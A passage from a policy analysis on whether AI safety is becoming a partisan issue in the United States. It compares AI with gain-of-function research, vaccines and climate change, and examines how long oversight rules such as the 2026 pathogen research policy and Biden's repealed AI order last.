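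The differences between outlets are statistically significant but small. Cramér's V measures how strongly two categories are related, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). For a comparison like this one, it is the square root of the chi-square statistic divided by the number of articles:

Discrimination: √(116.52 ÷ 7,893) ≈ 0.12

Safety and failures of AI systems: √(16.56 ÷ 7,893) ≈ 0.05

In the articles Allaham and colleagues studied, an outlet's political leaning barely predicted whether an article mentioned an AI system's safety. Only about 460 of the articles came from right-leaning outlets. The researchers also had to leave out paywalled articles, and their data end two years before the "hoax" posts.

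There is little other research on slant. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) cites a comparison of The New York Times and The Guardian as showing that left-leaning papers emphasized fairness and inequality, while center-right sources emphasized competition and national leadership. Neither newspaper is conservative, so the comparison is weak evidence about the right. Allaham and colleagues mention one earlier study that found a similar division in British coverage in 2018, and another that found no strong polarization in headlines about ChatGPT a few years later.

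### The missing experiment

The most direct way to measure how party cues affect opinion on AI would be to describe the same policy to two randomly assigned groups and tell only one of them which leader supports or opposes it. No published experiment seems to have done this for AI safety rules. The closest is *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024), which told people about a deceptive use of AI, attributed it to one party or the other, and measured support for a moratorium on AI. That tests how people react to a party's misconduct, not whether they adopt its position.

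Without such an experiment, the best available evidence is the timing of changes in opinion. *Support for AI Development* (2024) measured opinion every day in 2024 and found that Republicans' support for developing AI rose above Democrats'. It offers several possible reasons, including Elon Musk's growing association with AI and the upcoming change of president, but cannot separate them. It also warns that AI could become politicized as climate science did. Republicans' support overtook Democrats' almost two years before Trump's "hoax" posts, so a partisan gap in 2026 is not by itself evidence that the posts caused it.

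An experiment of moderate size could detect the effect of a strong cue. With 500 Republicans in each group, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would be about 6 points before weighting. Such an experiment could detect a 15-point drop in support for mandatory safety tests among Republicans told that Trump opposed the tests. It could easily miss a drop of 3 or 4 points, and Skytte's experiment with real news articles suggests that a single cue often has only a modest effect.

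## Which features predict that a risk becomes partisan

By late 2026, AI resembled virus research after the pandemic in that President Trump had taken a side and China was part of the argument. It also resembled genetically modified food, because each party was still divided and AI had not caused a disaster that one party could blame on the other.

### Seven features compared

The first table covers three subjects on which the public was little divided by party. Some of the vaccine entries refer to the HPV vaccine, which was the main exception before 2020.

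| Feature | Virus research, 2011–2019 | Vaccines before 2020 | Genetically modified food |
|---|---|---|---|
| A party leader takes one side | No. Obama's officials wrote the review rules and Trump's carried them out. | No. Health boards usually set school requirements. | No. Obama signed a compromise between a Republican and a Democrat. |
| Blame falls on someone linked to the other party | No. Both parties criticized CDC under both presidents. | No. Merck, the company at the center of the HPV dispute, had given money to a Republican governor. | No. Scientists found no solid evidence of harm. |
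| The remedy burdens one party's supporters or donors | No. The funding pause affected 18 projects. | Partly. Religious conservatives objected to compulsory HPV vaccination. | Partly. Labels burdened food companies and growers, who had allies in both parties. |
| People see those giving the warning as partisan | No. Scientists argued on both sides. | Partly. A group that religious conservatives distrusted promoted the HPV vaccine. | Partly. Environmental groups helped lead the campaign for labels. |
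| A dramatic event forces people to take sides | No. The 2014 accidents made nobody ill. | No. States added most vaccines quietly. | No. A Vermont law brought the issue to Congress. |
| A foreign rival plays a part | No. The best-known experiments came from American and Dutch scientists. | No. The arguments were about American schools. | No. The arguments were about American labels. |
| Each party disagrees within itself | Unclear. Neither party had a position. | Yes. Texas Republicans overturned their own governor's HPV order. | Yes. Farm-state Democrats often sided with growers. |

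The second table covers three subjects that did divide the parties, along with AI.

| Feature | Virus research since 2020 | Climate change | Vaccines since 2020 | AI, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A party leader takes one side | Yes. Trump endorsed the lab-leak theory. | Yes. Clinton campaigned for a climate treaty. | Yes. Biden ordered a vaccine-or-test rule for large employers. | Partly. Trump called the danger a hoax, then accepted some guardrails. |
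| Blame falls on someone linked to the other party | Yes. Republicans blamed Fauci, whom Biden pardoned. | No. Almost everyone's emissions contribute. | Partly. Republicans lost trust in Fauci. | No. AI has caused no comparable disaster. |
| The remedy burdens one party's supporters or donors | Partly. Limits burden scientists, whom Democrats trust more. | Yes. Regulation conflicts with many Republicans' free-market beliefs. | Partly. Mandates covered everyone, but more Republicans objected. | Partly. Rules burden companies that fund both parties. |
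| People see those giving the warning as partisan | Yes. Republican politicians were the best-known early voices. | Yes. Democratic politicians featured heavily in the news. | Partly. Biden promoted the vaccines, but so did Trump. | Partly. Amodei funds a pro-safety network, but Musk, a Republican donor, also wants oversight. |
| A dramatic event forces people to take sides | Yes. The pandemic killed more than a million Americans. | No. Warming is gradual. | Yes. Everyone had to decide whether to get vaccinated. | No. Warnings have not forced voters to choose. |
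| A foreign rival plays a part | Yes. The suspected laboratory was in China. | Partly. Senators objected to treaties that exempted developing countries. | No. The dispute was about American mandates. | Yes. Trump says a slowdown would help China. |
| Each party disagrees within itself | Partly. Senate Democrats split over a review board. | Less than before. Six Republican senators backed emissions limits in 2003. | Partly. Some Trump supporters booed his advice to get vaccinated. | Yes. Republicans disagree about state laws, Democrats about how strict to be. |

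A party leader took a side in all three divided cases and in none of the three undivided ones. No other feature clearly appears in all three divided cases, so none of the others seems to be required for a split. The leader did not have to belong to the party whose views changed most, since Republicans seem to have reacted against Clinton and Biden, who were Democrats.

A leader's position doesn't fully explain why a risk becomes partisan, however. Republicans were already 17 points more likely than Democrats to suspect a laboratory origin before Trump endorsed the idea. Their support for school vaccine requirements also fell before the party's national leaders did much about them. And leaders often adopt positions their voters already like, so voters can influence leaders too.

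The parties divided over climate change without a sudden disaster or a single culprit, and over vaccines without a foreign rival, so none of these is necessary for a risk to become partisan. But a disaster seems to make the parties split much faster. *Political Identity Over Personal Impact*, a study of early American reactions to COVID-19, cites a poll from early May 2020 in which 92 percent of Democrats and 35 percent of Republicans opposed reopening the economy immediately. That 57-point gap opened within months of the first American cases, while the parties took decades to move that far apart on climate change.

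Disagreement within the parties seems to slow a split between them, as it did on genetically modified food. But that disagreement can disappear, as it did on climate change, where no Republican in Congress voted for the 2022 Inflation Reduction Act.

### Does AI have a party leader's cue?

*As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (Sanders and Schneier, March 2026) said that few leaders were taking a strong stand on AI. By September, Trump was taking one, and *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) described him as "all gas, no brakes," while congressional Democrats agreed that AI was urgent but had no common plan. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, wanted to ban superintelligence, with up to 20 years in prison for violators. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wanted a bipartisan committee to investigate.

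Some Republicans broke with Trump. Mike Rogers, a Trump ally running for the Senate in Michigan, said Amodei's warning had convinced him that "we must slow down development." John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, was working with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, on a plan to make companies test for and report catastrophic risks. Saunders (2026), in *AIPolitics 18*, described the Republicans who favor AI as split three ways despite appearing united.

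Voters were much more divided over Trump's handling of AI than over AI safety. In the mid-September poll *Trump and AI*, 86 percent of Democrats and 18 percent of Republicans disapproved of his handling of AI, a gap of 68 points. Democrats were only 7 points more likely than Republicans to put safety ahead of innovation. Most voters therefore had not yet treated AI safety as a question about Trump. Many also had no party to follow, since Pew Research Center (2026) found in July that 51 percent of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy.

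### Which party takes which side

Republicans wrote most of the bills restricting virus research, which would have been hard to predict from ideology because they usually oppose new regulation. Republicans were more worried than Democrats about AI in 2021 and 2023 but less worried by late 2026.

Chance may have something to do with it. Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019), in *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*, tested this with 4,581 Americans in two experiments. The first worked as follows:

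1. Macy and colleagues wrote 20 statements on unfamiliar issues, such as banning cryptocurrencies, that few people would already associate with a party.
2. They randomly assigned participants to ten separate groups, or "worlds."
3. In eight worlds, participants could see which party's members had been more likely to agree with each statement so far. In the other two they could not.

Seeing the parties' positions more than doubled the average difference between Democrats and Republicans. Among strong partisans, it rose from about 10 points to 29. But the direction of the difference was unpredictable. For 13 of the 20 statements, Democrats were more supportive in some worlds and Republicans in others. The first ten people's answers in a world were a better predictor of later answers there (a correlation of 0.67) than the opinions of people who could not see the parties' positions.

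In the second experiment, people could win a $100 prize for predicting which party would agree with each statement, and they were asked to explain their party's position first. This time the opinions of people who had not seen the parties' positions were the better predictor (0.69, compared with 0.42 for the first ten people). Early participants seem to matter most when people don't think about why their party might hold a view.

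Both experiments used issues on which people had weak opinions, and left out news coverage, campaigns and lobbying. Voters have since heard plenty about AI, and companies have spent heavily to influence them, so the results are weaker evidence about AI in 2026 than about AI in 2021.

The opposing view is that new issues follow old divisions. Saunders, in *AIPolitics 19*, predicts that AI will "sort into partisan politics the same way trade and immigration did." This could easily happen with jobs or data centers, on which Democrats are already more critical. But trade is an awkward example because the parties have changed their positions on it. An old division can make a split more likely without showing which party will take which side.

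*How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, examines how state legislators avoided partisan division in the early years of AI policy. It draws on a survey of 129 legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and on laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. It identifies four things that can set off partisan conflict: how people define the problem, which remedy they propose, who takes part, and which existing policy area the issue joins. For example, an Idaho bill dealt with algorithms that estimate whether a defendant is safe to release before trial. Its supporters presented it as a matter of transparency instead of criminal justice reform. The cash bail industry, which the algorithms threatened, helped build support for regulation.

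Jacobson and colleagues suspect that some of the agreement was a "pseudo-consensus." Both parties could support mild rules, Republicans because the burden was low and Democrats because the rules might lead to stronger ones. If so, the parties should divide as proposals become stricter. The recent state laws on frontier AI models don't clearly fit this pattern. Illinois required yearly audits, and no House member voted against the bill, while California's milder law divided its legislature. The study also covered only bills that became law, so it left out any bills that partisan conflict stopped. Only about 2 percent of invited legislators answered the survey.

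### Who gives the warning

The best experiment on what happens when scientists take a political side concerns the journal Nature's endorsement of Joe Biden for president in 2020. In *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, Zhang (2023) surveyed 4,260 Americans between July 28 and August 10, 2021. A random half read a summary of the endorsement with a screenshot, and the others read about the journal's new visual design. The main analysis covered the 3,885 participants who preferred Biden or Trump.

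The endorsement greatly reduced Trump supporters' trust in Nature. Their rating of how well informed it was fell by 0.85 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers vary), and their rating of its impartiality fell by 0.63. Biden supporters' ratings barely rose. Even without hearing of the endorsement, Trump supporters had rated the journal's knowledge 0.39 standard deviations below Biden supporters' rating. The endorsement added 0.96 to that gap:

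(0.39 + 0.96) ÷ 0.39 ≈ 3.5

The gap was therefore about three and a half times as wide among people who had read about the endorsement.

Reading about the endorsement also changed Trump supporters' behavior. Zhang offered participants articles about how well vaccines worked against new COVID-19 variants and let them choose the source. Among Trump supporters, about 23 percent of those who had read about the endorsement asked for Nature's article, compared with 37 percent of those who had not. Trump supporters' trust in American scientists generally also fell, but by much less, between 0.13 and 0.16 standard deviations. Zhang found little evidence that the endorsement changed participants' opinions of Biden or Trump.

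The effect on trust was two to three times as large among Trump supporters who had thought an endorsement very unlikely as among those who were sure Nature had made one. This suggests they were learning something new about the journal, not just reacting to a reminder of politics. But Zhang measured opinions only once, right after people read the message, so the effect may not have lasted. Nature is also unusually famous, so an endorsement by a lesser-known journal might do less damage to trust in scientists as a whole.

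Endorsing a candidate may damage credibility more than supporting a policy. Zhang cites an earlier experiment in which scientists who advocated climate policies lost little or no credibility. A researcher who calls for testing AI models may therefore risk less than an executive who funds a super PAC, which is closer to Nature's endorsement of a candidate.

Research on pandemic plans suggests that polarization also depends on who speaks. Between August and November 2020, Van Boven and colleagues asked 13,000 people in seven countries, including 3,300 in the United States, to evaluate one of two plans for managing COVID-19. The University of Colorado Boulder summarized their finding as "Politicians polarize, experts depolarize." The finding is encouraging for AI only as long as people in both parties still regard the experts as nonpartisan.

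### How AI resembles virus research

When experts disagree widely about a danger, as they do about gain-of-function research and AI, partisans can usually find one who supports their side. Estimates of how often an enhanced flu virus would cause a pandemic differed by a factor of more than three million. On AI, Amodei wanted a slowdown, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia thought people were too alarmed. Virus researchers could at least count past laboratory accidents, but there is no record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate the risk.

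In both fields, some of the people who warn about a danger also help create it. Ron Fouchier altered H5N1 to learn whether it could spread between mammals. The leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have asked for a slower pace while building more powerful models. This dual role makes their motives easy to question. Critics accused virologists of hiding or playing down a danger to protect their research, while Trump's allies accuse AI companies of exaggerating one to win favorable rules. David Sacks answered the companies' warnings by telling them to slow themselves down.

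China is the third similarity, but it affects the two debates differently. Suspicion of China gave politicians a reason to restrict virus research, and the Senate approved a ban on funding such work there without a recorded vote. Competition with China gives opponents of AI regulation their best-known argument. Fear of China could therefore divide the parties on AI even if it unites them on virus research.

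So far the argument about China has divided Republicans at least as clearly as it has divided the parties. In Politico's May 2026 poll, 54 percent of Trump voters who did not identify with his MAGA movement put safe, well-regulated AI first, even if China developed the technology faster. MAGA voters split 42 to 42 percent. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports an April survey of 2,702 registered voters by the polling firm Change Research. A majority chose stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead. Republicans were less supportive than Democrats, but more of them favored regulation than opposed it.

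Voters may not think the United States has much of a lead in AI to protect. In July, only 17 percent of Republicans and 9 percent of Democrats told Pew Research Center that the country was ahead, and more people in each party thought China was.

### How AI differs from virus research

Federal grants pay for much virus research, while AI is a large private industry that spends on both parties' candidates. That gives politicians in each party a reason not to attack the industry. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrat and Republican Politicians Are Both Terrified*, argued that neither party was willing to take advantage of public distrust of AI companies before the midterms. That was too strong, since Democrats ran ads attacking technology companies in most of the closest races, but the ads were mostly about electricity bills and donors, not losing control of AI.

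People also use AI every day, whereas most have never knowingly encountered gain-of-function research. They can therefore form their own opinions of chatbots without relying on politicians. This experience will probably do little to prevent a partisan split over AI risk, though, because people learn little from using a chatbot about whether a much more powerful system could escape human control.

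Whether AI risk becomes partisan could depend heavily on who loses jobs. Limits on virus experiments threatened few people's work, but AI could affect workers in both parties. Ortutay and Sanders report that most Republicans and Democrats thought it important for the government to protect workers. If job losses fell mainly on groups that already support one party, the issue could become part of existing disputes about taxes and welfare. If both Republican truck drivers and Democratic office workers lost jobs, politicians would find it harder to treat AI as the other party's concern.

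AI also has no equivalent of the pandemic or of Fauci. *AI Politics Polarization and Chaos*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that AI safety is in the position pandemic safety was in "just before COVID-19." The comparison is partly right, because the parties' views on safety rules are still fairly close. But party leaders ignored virus research before 2020, whereas Trump has already called the danger of AI a hoax. AI could therefore divide the parties without a disaster, as climate change did.

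### The limits of the comparison

Seven features that can each be present or absent make 128 possible combinations, but the tables contain only six cases with a known outcome. Two of the three divided cases grew out of the COVID-19 pandemic, so they are not independent. If they are counted as one, every conclusion about divided risks comes from two examples.

The features tend to occur together, too. The pandemic brought a disaster, a culprit and a president's statements within a few months, so no one can tell from that case which mattered most. Researchers also chose to study climate change and vaccines largely because those subjects had become partisan. Anyone who knows the outcome is tempted to score a doubtful feature "yes." In a fairer test, researchers would choose risks without regard to whether they had divided the parties, and people would score the features before learning the outcome.

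Given those limits, a prominent politician taking a side is the only feature that looks close to necessary for a risk to become partisan. A disaster, a culprit and a foreign rival probably speed up a split or make it angrier. The evidence is too weak to tell whether the remedy matters more than the reputation of those giving the warning.

### If an AI disaster had a partisan culprit

If an AI system killed many people and its developer was close to one party, both parties would pay more attention to AI, but they would probably divide first over whether to trust the developer. Republicans and Democrats trusted Fauci about equally in April 2020 and were far apart two years later. The parties would probably divide next over the cause, with the developer's allies more willing to blame a user, a hacker or a foreign government. They might divide least over support for safety rules, as they did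 on virus research.

Which company caused an AI disaster could also determine which party became more worried. OpenAI has a better reputation among Republicans, and its president has helped fund a super PAC network that favors light regulation. If OpenAI caused the disaster, Democrats would have more reason to treat it as proof that AI needed strict control. Trump has attacked Anthropic, so a disaster caused by one of its models might lead Republicans to support limits they had opposed. A similar change happened after 2020, when restricting virus research became mainly a Republican cause.

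The parties would not necessarily split. Both turned against EcoHealth Alliance once they agreed that it had broken the rules, and more than half of Republicans already have little confidence in AI companies. Much would depend on how soon investigators established the cause. The origin of COVID-19 remained uncertain for years, so each party could keep its own explanation. A company's records of what its model had done might help settle the cause sooner, if the company released them and both parties trusted the people who examined them.

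## How long oversight rules last when parties disagree

The Biden administration published a new policy on risky pathogen research in May 2024, to take effect a year later. The day before it was due to start, President Trump ordered officials to replace it, and the replacement was stricter. Trump also repealed Biden's main order on AI, but put nothing comparable in its place.

### The Biden policy of 2024

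The 2024 policy required special reviews for more studies, partly because of concern about U.S.-funded work on bat viruses in Wuhan. It was still narrower than a version officials had floated in 2023, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024).

People on both sides of the old argument liked the policy. Marc Lipsitch, the longtime critic of the ferret experiments, gave it an A minus, Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported in the New York Times. His main complaint was that the public would learn little about the research under review. Gigi Gronvall, a biosafety specialist at Johns Hopkins University, also welcomed the policy but said its success depended on how health officials interpreted it.

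The policy had two large gaps. Agencies such as NIH still decided which of their own projects needed the tougher review. The policy also covered only federally funded work, and experts cited by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health wanted Congress to extend it to all such research, regardless of who funded it.

The year-long delay gave laboratories time to prepare, but it also meant that a presidential election took place before the policy took effect. Unlike the general White House memorandum of January 2025, Trump's order of May 5 named this policy and gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace it. The order is therefore a much clearer case than the memorandum of a new administration reversing its predecessor.

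### The suspensions of 2025

Trump ordered agencies to stop funding "dangerous" gain-of-function research in countries such as China and to suspend it elsewhere until a new policy was ready. The Congressional Research Service (2025) could not tell which rules applied in the meantime, because the order had stopped the 2024 policy without clearly restoring the older ones.

NIH stopped considering new grants for such work within two days. In a June notice quoted by the University of Maine, NIH said it would terminate projects run by foreign entities in countries of concern or in countries without adequate oversight, and suspend the rest. It suspended 40 projects in July.

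The list disappointed many of the people who had wanted it. *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research* (Britschgi, 2025) reported that it included almost no viruses, but did include bacteria and fungi that posed little risk to the public. Richard Ebright, a critic of gain-of-function research at Rutgers, accused NIH's virology staff of having "simply nullified the executive order" by failing to report their projects. Ebright may be right, but he had no direct role in compiling the list. The order's definition covered any infectious agent, so the bacteria are easier to explain than the missing viruses.

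The science office missed its September 2, 2025 deadline by more than ten months. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had advised NIH on the policy until August, told Britschgi that officials had argued about how much the public would see and whether agencies could bypass the process for national security reasons. Ebright feared the final policy would restrict only research in China and similar countries.

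### What the July 2026 policy prohibits

The final policy, dated July 20, 2026, also applies inside the United States. The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibits federal funding for an experiment that meets two conditions. It must seek, achieve or have a substantial risk of at least one of these outcomes:

1. making a biological agent more harmful
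2. weakening immunity to it or making a vaccine less effective
3. helping it resist treatment or avoid detection
4. making it more stable, more contagious or easier to spread
5. changing which species or tissues it can infect
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
7. creating or recreating an eradicated or extinct agent

To meet the new definition, the experiment must also be able to cause "significant negative societal consequences," such as an outbreak that overwhelms hospitals or heavy losses in farm trade. Earlier frameworks relied on a limited list of pathogens, as Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*. A list is easy to follow but misses anything not on it. The new definition can cover unforeseen dangers, but scientists have to judge for themselves whether it applies.

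The policy also bans federal funding for life sciences research in countries of concern, or by institutions and individuals of concern outside the United States. For research in other countries with weak oversight, the funding agency must assess the risk first.

Some experiments fall into a second category, "potential" dangerous research, because experts would expect one of the seven outcomes with more than a trivial likelihood. These can still receive money after a review:

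1. The lead scientist states in writing whether the project might qualify.
2. If it might, a committee of at least five experts at the scientist's institution helps to weigh its risks and benefits.
3. If an agency is considering the project, the scientist and the committee write a fuller assessment and a plan to keep it from becoming dangerous research.
4. A single review body for the whole government makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days.
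5. The funding agency makes the decision.

The policy calls this an "independent third-party" body, but the funding agencies establish it and government officials sit on it with other experts. It only makes recommendations, whereas the board in Rand Paul's Risky Research Review Act could block funding. The policy's body may have its strongest power in auditing, since each year it can check up to a quarter of the statements in which scientists said their projects did not qualify.

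A scientist whose work unexpectedly appears to meet the definition must stop the work immediately and report it within 24 hours. Violators can lose their current funding and their eligibility for federal life sciences money for up to five years. The government may also hold an institution responsible for an employee's violation. Each award must also make compliance material to payment under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses from fraud.

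Agency heads can request a faster review, completed within 30 days, if the research responds to a declared health or agricultural emergency or is critical to national security. Purely computational work is exempt unless it involves a country, institution or person of concern. Private laboratories that receive no federal money are only encouraged to follow similar procedures, though refusing could hurt their chances of getting federal money later. The policy acknowledges that ending all such research would require an act of Congress.

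### Mixed reactions

In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH director Jay Bhattacharya called the policy the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research. Lipsitch was less enthusiastic than he had been in 2024. He said officials could carry out the policy in ways that "range from too permissive to too restrictive," according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). Gronvall thought the government intended to "put a chill on all kinds of research" on infectious diseases.

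ASM (2026), a society of microbiologists, said the broad definitions would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reported that ASM's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, wanted the government to fund safer facilities and training instead. Felicia Goodrum, a microbiologist at Dartmouth, told Czopek that institutions and funding agencies already reviewed experiments carefully.

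The complaint about vagueness is justified. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist who once served on the federal advisory board, gave Czopek the example of scientists making antibiotic-resistant bacteria to develop drugs that work in a different way. That appears to fit the third outcome on the list, but whether the ban applies depends on how much damage the bacteria could do. According to a footnote, officials should also weigh the possible medical benefit, yet the policy's opening paragraph says that some research should not happen "in any circumstance." Reviewers could therefore cite the policy to either reject or approve the project, depending on how cautious they are.

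### Did the policy take effect in November?

Reporters expected the policy to take effect in mid-November 2026, but the policy has several deadlines. Agencies had until October 18 to establish the review body and until November 17 to issue guidance. Research institutions have until January 16, 2027 to form their committees.

NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) says that projects flagged in 2025 will stay paused until both NIH has issued its own requirements and the review body exists.

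It is unclear whether that happened on time. In late November, Harvard Medical School still listed the policy among future changes and mentioned no NIH guidance, but its page may have been out of date, since the newest NIH notice on it was from November 16, the day before the deadline. If the system was not yet working, some projects had been on hold for about 16 months under rules that were supposed to be temporary.

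A separate problem, incomplete public disclosure, has persisted under both parties. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that the health department has procedures for assessing the risks of pathogen research but does not always share key information about them with the public. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) recommended publishing more, including the steps taken to reduce risks. The department neither agreed nor disagreed, as it had in 2023, under Biden, when GAO asked it to define its terms more clearly and explain who reviewed risky proposals. By December 2025 it had not carried out the 2023 recommendations.

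The July 2026 policy partly addresses this by requiring the new review body to publish a yearly report on its recommendations. The body can leave out information about national security, confidential business matters or individuals, so the report's value will depend on how widely officials use those exceptions.

### Biden's AI order and its repeal

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on October 30, 2023. The part most relevant to AI risk required companies training the most powerful models, those using more than 10^26 computing operations, to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, protections against theft and safety test results. Biden based the requirement on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents some power over industry for national defense. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly, but had not finished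 it when Biden left office.

The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI. Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, along with dozens of Biden's other actions. The order had lasted less than 15 months. Three days later, Trump told officials to review everything agencies had done under it and to suspend or rescind whatever hindered American leadership in AI.

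Some of Biden's AI policies survived in another form. His budget office had told federal agencies to appoint chief AI officers and take precautions before using AI in ways that could affect people's rights or safety. Trump's budget office replaced those instructions in April 2025 but kept the officers and many of the precautions. These policies applied to the government's own use of AI and placed few direct burdens on companies, which may be why they were less controversial.

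The AI Safety Institute survived too, with a different name and mission. The Commerce Department had set it up within the National Institute of Standards and Technology after Biden's order. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test their models before release. Congress did not pass a bipartisan Senate bill that would have written the institute into law.

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and dropped safety as its stated purpose. The center became the industry's main contact in the government for testing and voluntary standards. It would also evaluate foreign AI systems and oppose foreign regulations that burdened American companies. It kept much of the institute's technical work, including testing whether models could help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons, and continued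 to work with OpenAI and Anthropic.

Trump ended both sets of rules within four months because his officials thought Biden's pathogen policy was too weak and Biden's AI policy was too restrictive.

### What makes laws last

In *After Enactment*, Berry, Burden and Howell (2010) followed every federal domestic program created between 1971 and 2003 and found that programs are less permanent than people often assume. Congress was more likely to end, restructure or cut a program when the balance of seats between the parties had changed substantially since its creation.

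Many of those programs funded grants or services, so applying the result to safety rules is an inference. The study also compared the party makeup of Congress at different times, but did not look at whether each program had originally passed with votes from both parties. It therefore supports the view that a change in party control endangers programs, but does not show that a bipartisan vote protects them.

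*Reforms at Risk* (Patashnik, 2008) argues that a reform lasts if it gives people and companies a stake in keeping it. Two laws passed with bipartisan support illustrate this. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 let airlines choose their own routes and fares. The airlines reorganized their businesses around that freedom, and Congress abolished the agency that had controlled them, so going back would have been very hard. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 removed many tax breaks in exchange for lower rates. It created no comparably strong group to defend the simpler system, and Congress gradually added new breaks.

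AI rules could create supporters in a similar way. Auditing firms, for example, will have a financial reason to defend Illinois's audit requirement. Developers that have already paid for safety teams may prefer to keep a rule that makes their competitors do the same. But this effect is far from certain, because a company will gain little from a requirement that it finds expensive and its competitors can easily satisfy.

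Review of pathogen research has had fewer likely defenders. It protects the general public, most of whom barely know it exists, but it directly burdens scientists. The committees that institutions must now form could change that slightly, because their members will have jobs and expertise connected to the rules.

Rules can also last because the parties don't fight over them, since a rule's legal form matters most once someone in power wants to get rid of it. NIH introduced safety guidelines for genetic engineering in the 1970s. They were never a statute, but they survived eight changes of party in the White House and have lasted about 50 years, compared with less than 15 months for Biden's AI order. In August, after holding listening sessions around the country, NIH (2026) proposed replacing the guidelines with a broader policy on biological hazards.

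### Which legal forms are hardest to undo?

The table compares what a hostile president or Congress could do to different forms of AI oversight. The times are rough estimates and assume courts do not intervene.

| Form | Example | What a hostile successor could undo | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pledge | The White House accord of September 2026 | All of it, by no longer asking companies to comply | Immediately |
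| Executive order | Biden's 2023 AI order | All of it, except regulations already completed under it | One day |
| Office inside an agency | The AI Safety Institute | Its name, mission, staff or existence, if no law protects it | Days to months |
| Agency regulation | Biden's reporting rule, if he had finished it | The whole rule, after a new rulemaking process | Often a year or more, but sooner if Congress overturns a recent rule |
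| Federal statute | The FRONTIER Act, if Congress passes it | Enforcement at first, then funding, then the law itself | Days for enforcement, a budget cycle for funding, often years for repeal |
| Independent commission | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, as a possible model | Its membership, and through that its decisions | Years if members serve full terms, days if a president can fire them |
| State law | California's SB 53 | Its effect, if Congress overrides it | As soon as a federal law takes effect |

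A federal statute is much harder to undo than an executive order, because repealing it usually takes 60 votes in the Senate as well as a majority in the House. But a president can leave a statute in place and stop enforcing it. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2010, and in February 2025 the bureau's acting director told the staff to stop most of their work. A statute that sets deadlines and lets outsiders sue would be harder to ignore than one that leaves enforcement to the president's appointees.

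An independent commission is meant to be harder for a president to control, because the law gives its members fixed terms and limits the reasons he can fire them. That protection weakened in 2025, when Trump fired Democratic members of several commissions, including the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), without claiming the kind of misconduct the law required. The Supreme Court let him keep one FTC member out of office while her case continued. A new AI commission would probably still be harder to redirect than an office like the AI Safety Institute, whose mission one cabinet secretary changed with an announcement.

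No president can repeal state laws, so Trump's order of December 2025 could only discourage them. A hostile party would have to win control of California, New York and Illinois to repeal all three frontier AI laws, but Congress could override all three with a single act. A federal law would protect people in every state, but if it replaced the state laws and a later administration stopped enforcing it, there would be no state laws to fall back on.

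Voluntary pledges can outlast stricter rules, even though a company can break one without a penalty from regulators. OpenAI's and Anthropic's testing agreements survived the change of president, while Biden's mandatory reporting did not. Nobody had much reason to attack agreements the companies had accepted. But because the agreements relied on consent, they could not force an unwilling company to do anything, so a legal duty is more useful against the company most likely to refuse.

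A law can also require the government to have a policy without specifying its contents. The July 2026 pathogen policy cites a section of the December 2022 spending law, which included a version of the bipartisan PREVENT Pandemics Act. It cites the same section for future reviews, which must happen at least every four years. The law outlasted Biden's policy and gave Trump's officials part of the authority for theirs. Such a law keeps a subject on the government's agenda but does little to stop a president from writing a weak policy.

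### The case for partisan rules

Supporters of strict oversight might reasonably prefer a partisan victory to a lasting compromise. None of the earlier federal policies, from the 2014 pause to Biden's, prohibited dangerous gain-of-function research outright. The first to do so came from an administration whose leading health officials believed such research had caused the COVID-19 pandemic, and whose party had attacked Anthony Fauci over it for five years.

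Bipartisan rules can also be weak because each side drops whatever the other dislikes. The 2016 compromise on genetically modified food, for example, overrode Vermont's stricter labeling law. A weak AI law could be worse than none if it overrode stronger state laws, since it might be just as hard to repeal as a strong one.

Partisan laws sometimes last, too. No Republican voted for the Affordable Care Act in 2010, and Republicans failed to repeal it in 2017 even though they controlled Congress and the presidency. By then millions of people had health insurance because of the law, which gave it the kind of support Patashnik describes. But later that year Congress eliminated the tax penalty for people without insurance. The law's benefits survived better than the burden it imposed, and AI safety rules would mostly impose burdens on companies, with benefits that few voters could see.

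The pathogen policy is also stricter as written than it has been in practice so far. The final policy came fourteen months after Trump's order, and the projects NIH suspended in the meantime were mostly not the ones critics feared. The policy's strictness will also depend on how reviewers distinguish dangerous research, which it bans, from "potential" dangerous research, which can still be funded after a review.

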